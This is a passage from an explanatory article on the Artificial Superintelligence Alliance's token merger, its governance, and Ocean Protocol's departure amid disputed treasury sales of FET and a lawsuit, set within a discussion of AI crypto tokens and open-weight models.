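Prices can also move for reasons that have little to do with a project's work. Mafrur's (2025) review of the main projects, *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, cites research showing that AI-related tokens made abnormal gains after OpenAI released ChatGPT, peaking at more than 41% within two weeks. Holders profited from the success of a company the tokens were supposed to challenge. They also bear the risk of price falls, and FET's price has since fallen.

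Mafrur also compared where ten of these projects do their computing. Only Cortex, which is unrelated to the alliance's robotics model of the same name, ran its AI mainly on a blockchain. The others did most or all of the work on ordinary computers and used the blockchain for payments, records and coordination. Fetch.ai's agents also run this way, using the blockchain mainly to settle payments or check identities.

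Running the models on ordinary computers is sensible because blockchains are far too slow to run large AI models. It doesn't prove that the projects are centralized, since the computers may belong to many people. But customers have to trust whoever runs them, because a blockchain record that someone paid for an answer doesn't show that the right model produced it. Mafrur concludes that many projects copy the structure of a centralized AI service and add token payments and voting.

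A token can make access harder. Fetch.ai launched ASI-1 Mini as a product for FET holders, with free and paid tiers. Mafrur points out that having to buy tokens and manage a digital wallet deters businesses and people without technical knowledge, who can get a similar service elsewhere with a credit card.

The best reply is that tokens can pay for work that contributors could not otherwise afford to do. Mafrur accepts that staking, token sales and automatic revenue sharing could finance AI development. Covenant-72B, for example, used a blockchain called Bittensor to reward participants for useful contributions, and few people would lend out eight data-center GPUs without payment.

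Bitcoin shows that token rewards can attract investment on the scale that frontier AI needs. Epoch AI values the equipment behind Bitcoin at about $30 billion, roughly the price of a data center that could train a frontier model. The comparison is only about money, because Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, had enough power at its peak to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days, but that is less than a hundredth of the computing such a data center could provide.

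That is an argument for paying contributors in tokens, whether or not they own the result. Covenant-72B's participants earned rewards, but Lidin and colleagues released the model's weights under a license that lets anyone use them for free, so nobody gained an exclusive asset that could pay dividends for years.

### Open-weight models from ordinary companies

Companies that publish their models' weights have already widened access without using a blockchain. A firm can download such a model, adapt it to its own business and run it on its own or rented machines. The firm doesn't need permission for each request, and the developer cannot raise the price of a copy the firm already has. Kahn (2025), in *Outside the U.S. and Europe, the momentum of China's open source AI*, described the spread of Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen.

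Some American companies use them too. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied a lot on Qwen, which he called very good, fast and cheap.

The alliance's own computing service also depends on open models. The Defiant's *ASI:Cloud exits beta and starts delivering enterprise-grade AI workloads* describes a service that runs leading open-source models and lets customers pay in FET or stablecoins, tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency. Customers do not have to prove their identity, which could help people whom other cloud companies turn away. CUDOS, the alliance member that supplies the computing, reported more than 1,000 users and 6 billion word fragments processed in November 2025 in *The ASI:Cloud Download* (2025). That averages about 2,300 fragments a second, so people were using the service, but on a small scale.

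Nobody can recall an open-weight model to stop its misuse, and some American politicians consider the Chinese models a security risk. Open weights also leave training to large companies like Alibaba. Airbnb can keep using a model it has downloaded, but it has no say in the next one and cannot make Alibaba publish it.

Shared ownership could in principle give users a say in how an AI model is run and some of the profits. For that to happen, a project would have to train a model that people want, give its contributors enforceable rights over it and earn enough to pay them. Fetch.ai has a working model and says that more than a million people have used it, but it has not shown that any of them own part of the model.

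## Did the alliance itself avoid concentrated control?

When Sheikh and his partners set up the ASI Alliance in 2024, they had to share control of something valuable themselves. Sheikh proposed merging the tokens. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 260*, a podcast conversation from soon after the alliance voted in a fourth member, Goertzel says he had thought about such mergers before but expected them to be a nuisance, and that Sheikh got this one moving.

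### Three organizations and one token

Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol merged their tokens but stayed separate organizations, each with its own leaders, staff and treasury. A new foundation in Singapore would run what they shared. The law firm Mayer Brown likened this to a joint venture in *Three-Body Problem* (2024) and noted that the members had almost no obligation to work together. Goertzel hoped that a common token would give them a reason to. Ocean co-founder Trent McConaghy also expected a bigger token to be easier to trade and more visible to investors.

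From July 2024, people could swap SingularityNET's and Ocean's tokens for FET at fixed rates. Ocean's token, OCEAN, was worth 0.433226 FET. The members also planned to rename FET "ASI". Although the alliance was devoted to decentralization, it depended on centralized companies for this change. Goertzel explained that the big cryptocurrency exchanges had to agree first. More than a year later, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, most exchanges still listed the token as FET.

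The members proposed a council of four, with Sheikh as chairman, Goertzel as chief executive, and McConaghy and his co-founder Bruce Pon representing Ocean. Admitting a new project, creating more tokens or changing the council's constitution would need approval from two-thirds of the council and a majority vote of token holders. Each of the three foundations would then have to ratify the decision.

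A two-thirds majority of four people requires three votes. Sheikh could not pass a proposal even with Goertzel's support, and Ocean's two founders could block anything together. So no one person or organization was in charge, although all four seats belonged to founders.

Token holders had much less power. They could reject a new member or an increase in supply, but the council decided whether they voted on anything else. Mayer Brown pointed out that neither the council nor the foundations had a fiduciary duty to token holders, meaning a legal duty to act in their interests. The firm also wondered how each foundation would identify its own voters once everybody held the same token.

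The three communities joined on different terms. Fetch.ai's token holders had to approve the merger in three separate votes, and SingularityNET's had to approve it by a supermajority, while Ocean joined without asking its token holders.

### One holder against 25,000

The alliance did hold votes. It announced in *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Proposes Addition of Cloud Compute Infrastructure Provider CUDOS* that it would admit CUDOS, a cloud computing company, only if majorities in both communities approved. The vote ran from 19 to 24 September 2024, and CUDOS joined. ASI Alliance's *ASI Governance Proposal* scheduled a snapshot for the opening day. A snapshot normally records how many tokens each wallet holds, so that organizations can count votes by token rather than by person.

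Turnout figures for the alliance's votes are hard to find, and so is a breakdown of who owns the most FET. The closest substitute is staking data. In *Beyond the Token Merger*, a July 2026 article on a news site whose reporters appear to be AI programs, Hayes counted about 557 million staked FET and 25,000 delegators, who stake tokens through the network's operators. That averages about 22,300 FET per delegator.

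In July 2025, Ocean's community treasury acquired 286 million FET. At one vote per token, a holder of that size has as many votes as 12,800 average delegators. It would outvote all 25,000 delegators, by 286 million votes to 279 million, if they voted with only half of their tokens.

Shareholders in ordinary companies also vote in proportion to the shares they hold. But a shareholder who is outvoted can still rely on directors' legal duties, and the alliance's token holders did not have that protection.

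### Where Ocean's tokens went

Ocean's treasury did not use its 286 million FET to win a vote. According to its critics, it sold nearly all of them.

The tokens were originally set aside for rewards. According to ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, in May 2023 Ocean put 719 million OCEAN, 51% of the total supply, into a shared wallet "for community incentives". The wallet was a multisig, which requires several keyholders to approve a transfer. In April 2024, the three founding members' joint merger plan still set aside about 700 million OCEAN for these rewards.

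In June 2025, OceanDAO, the collective that held the fund, set up a Cayman Islands entity called Ocean Expeditions and transferred its assets to it. On 1 July, 661,218,319 OCEAN from the fund became FET. Some news reports place this swap before the token merger, but Ocean says it happened a year after the merger opened.

Multiplying 661,218,319 tokens by the conversion rate of 0.433226 gives 286,456,967, which matches the number of FET in CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*. The fund therefore got the same rate as everybody else, and the dispute is about whether its managers had the right to swap and sell the tokens.

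Bubblemaps, a company that traces blockchain transactions, followed the FET from there. According to its figures, reported by the news site Unchained, the tokens were worth $191 million when the treasury received them. The treasury spread them over many wallets, and by 14 October it had sent nearly 270 million tokens, worth about $120 million, to the exchange Binance or to a dealer who arranges large private trades.

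Ocean left the alliance on 9 October. It said it wanted control over its own token and funding, and planned to use some future profits to buy back and destroy OCEAN. The remaining directors responded by suspending the bridge, the software that swapped OCEAN for FET, according to ASI Alliance's *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*. About 37,000 wallets still held unswapped OCEAN.

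The board also asked its lawyers whether the alliance's community could vote on what to do with 110 million FET that had not yet gone into the bridge, including destroying them. Destroying the tokens would tend to benefit existing FET holders and hurt people still waiting to swap their OCEAN. Those without any FET would presumably have had no vote.

### What each side says

The blockchain shows that the treasury swapped the tokens and sent most of them to places where people sell tokens. It does not show what happened to the tokens after they arrived, who gave the orders or whether anyone had promised not to sell.

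In posts collected in Bubblemaps' *Ocean Protocol FET Dump* (2025), Sheikh said that Ocean had "converted the community reward tokens for their own pockets." In his opinion, the same act by a stand-alone project would count as a "rug pull," in which founders abandon a project and keep the investors' money. Okoth (2025), in *Ocean Protocol’s Sudden Exit from ASI Alliance Triggers Legal Action*, reported that Sheikh planned to pay for a class action himself. On 21 October he offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify the people who controlled OceanDAO's wallet and their links to Ocean's foundation.

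Ocean called his statements "false, misleading, and libelous" (Okoth, 2025, *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens*). Its foundation said that Ocean Expeditions was an independent body that held the treasury solely for the community's benefit. It said that neither Ocean Expeditions nor OceanDAO had signed the merger agreement, so the treasury owed the alliance nothing. It also accused Fetch.ai of breaking the agreement by failing to put 110.9 million FET into the bridge. Pon separately defended spreading the tokens over 30 wallets.

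Ocean had complaints about the alliance too. According to Hayes, Ocean claimed that Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert its whole treasury into FET, and that it had refused because the treasury belonged to an independent party. Ocean also described the alliance's governance as slow and focused more on show than on products. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute this account.

Ocean could be right about the contract without answering Sheikh's complaint. OceanDAO may not have broken the merger agreement if it never signed it, but it could still have broken a promise to the people who expected those tokens as rewards. The alliance asked Ocean to point to any community vote that had approved the swap or the sales.

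Ocean's own account weakens the claim of independence, because it names Pon as the sole director of Ocean Expeditions, although he is one of several keyholders. A foundation and a treasury can be legally separate while the same person has great influence over both.

Ocean says Ocean Expeditions raised about $22.4 million for its community, less than a fifth of the value of the tokens that Bubblemaps traced to Binance and the dealer. Some of the tokens may have remained unsold, or the treasury may have accepted much lower prices. The treasury's accounts could explain the difference, and the alliance asked Ocean for an independent review.

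### An offer, then a lawsuit

In October 2025, Sheikh offered to drop his legal claims if Ocean returned the tokens. On 24 October, Cointelegraph posted that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET to settle the dispute. The settlement apparently fell through, and on 27 October Ocean insisted that the tokens had never belonged to the alliance.

On 4 November, the company Fetch Compute and three token holders sued Ocean's foundation, OceanDAO, Ocean Expeditions and co-founders Pon, McConaghy and Christina Pon in a federal court in New York. According to CryptoSlate, the plaintiffs allege fraud and breach of contract, among other things. They say the treasury sold about 263 million FET, more than a tenth of the tokens then in circulation, and they want compensation and any profits from the sales. A lawyer for Ocean's foundation called it a strange lawsuit that seemed "designed for consumption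 on social media".

In February 2026, defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025), that a New York court has no jurisdiction over people living in Romania and Germany or over a decentralized organization. Neither a ruling on that request nor a settlement seems to have become public by early December 2026, so no court has decided whether Ocean did anything wrong.

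Sheikh's side argues in this case that a few people controlled OceanDAO, a supposedly decentralized organization. If so, anyone considering joining a similar network should ask whether a few people control it too. The defendants' argument should also worry prospective members, because an organization with no clear location or owner may be hard to sue when it loses or misuses people's money.

### The price of FET

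FET lost about 81% of its value between the opening of the merger in July 2024 and late October 2025. According to Okoth, it fell 92% from its March high. Ocean denied that its actions caused the fall, and the timing partly supports that denial.

FET traded at $1.38 on 1 July 2024, when the merger opened, according to The Defiant's *AI-Focused ASI Alliance Aims To Onboard Cudos As Fourth Member*. Bubblemaps' valuation of the treasury's tokens implies a price of about 67 cents a year later, on the day of the swap. FET had therefore lost about half its value before the treasury had any of those 286 million tokens to sell.

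By 21 October 2025, the price had fallen a further 61%, to about 26 cents. The treasury was moving its FET toward the market during those months, and sales on that scale would normally push a price down. But prices also crashed across the cryptocurrency market on 10 October, the day after Ocean left. FET fell only about 4% on news of the departure, according to The Block. The treasury's sales probably made the later fall worse, but how much is unclear.

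Sheikh has a financial reason to blame Ocean. He runs Fetch.ai, which has its own treasury of tokens, and a low FET price makes it harder for the company to pay for its plans. Blaming a former partner also draws attention away from the token's performance under his chairmanship. Sheikh does not appear to have disclosed how much FET he owns, so outsiders can't tell how much he has lost or would gain if the price recovered. Ocean's founders have their own interest, since they want exchanges to list OCEAN again and investors to trust it.

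### Who made the decisions

The dispute partly supports Sheikh's case for decentralization. Bubblemaps could trace the treasury's tokens without anyone's permission. If a private company had quietly sold assets it had promised to its users, the users might have learned of it only from a leak or a lawsuit. Ocean also left the alliance in a day with its staff and organization intact, which a division of Google or Microsoft could not do.

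But the public record did not prevent anything. Bubblemaps published its findings more than three months after the swap, when most of the tokens had already gone. In 2024 Sheikh had presented blockchain records as a way for regulators to see who did what. In this case, the records showed only which wallets had acted, and Sheikh had to offer $250,000 for the keyholders' names.

Organizations held the freedom to leave the alliance. Ocean's foundation decided to join and later to leave, the remaining directors shut the bridge, and Binance stopped accepting OCEAN deposits. There is no sign that token holders voted on any of this. The members also had no authority of their own that could settle the dispute, so Sheikh's side went to court. He had conceded this same problem with enforcing standards a year earlier.

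The alliance avoided control by a single person or company, but its founders kept most of the important decisions and gave ordinary token holders little control. This arrangement fell far short of the "democratic" AI that Goertzel promised when the members announced their merger.

In April 2026, ASI Alliance's *Team* page listed Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS as members. Goertzel was still chief executive and Sheikh still chairman. It also listed Matt Hawkins, the head of CUDOS, and Janet Adams, SingularityNET's chief operating officer, who sits on the council. A month later, ASI Alliance's *Leadership and Governance* still named Pon and McConaghy as Ocean's representatives, seven months after they left.
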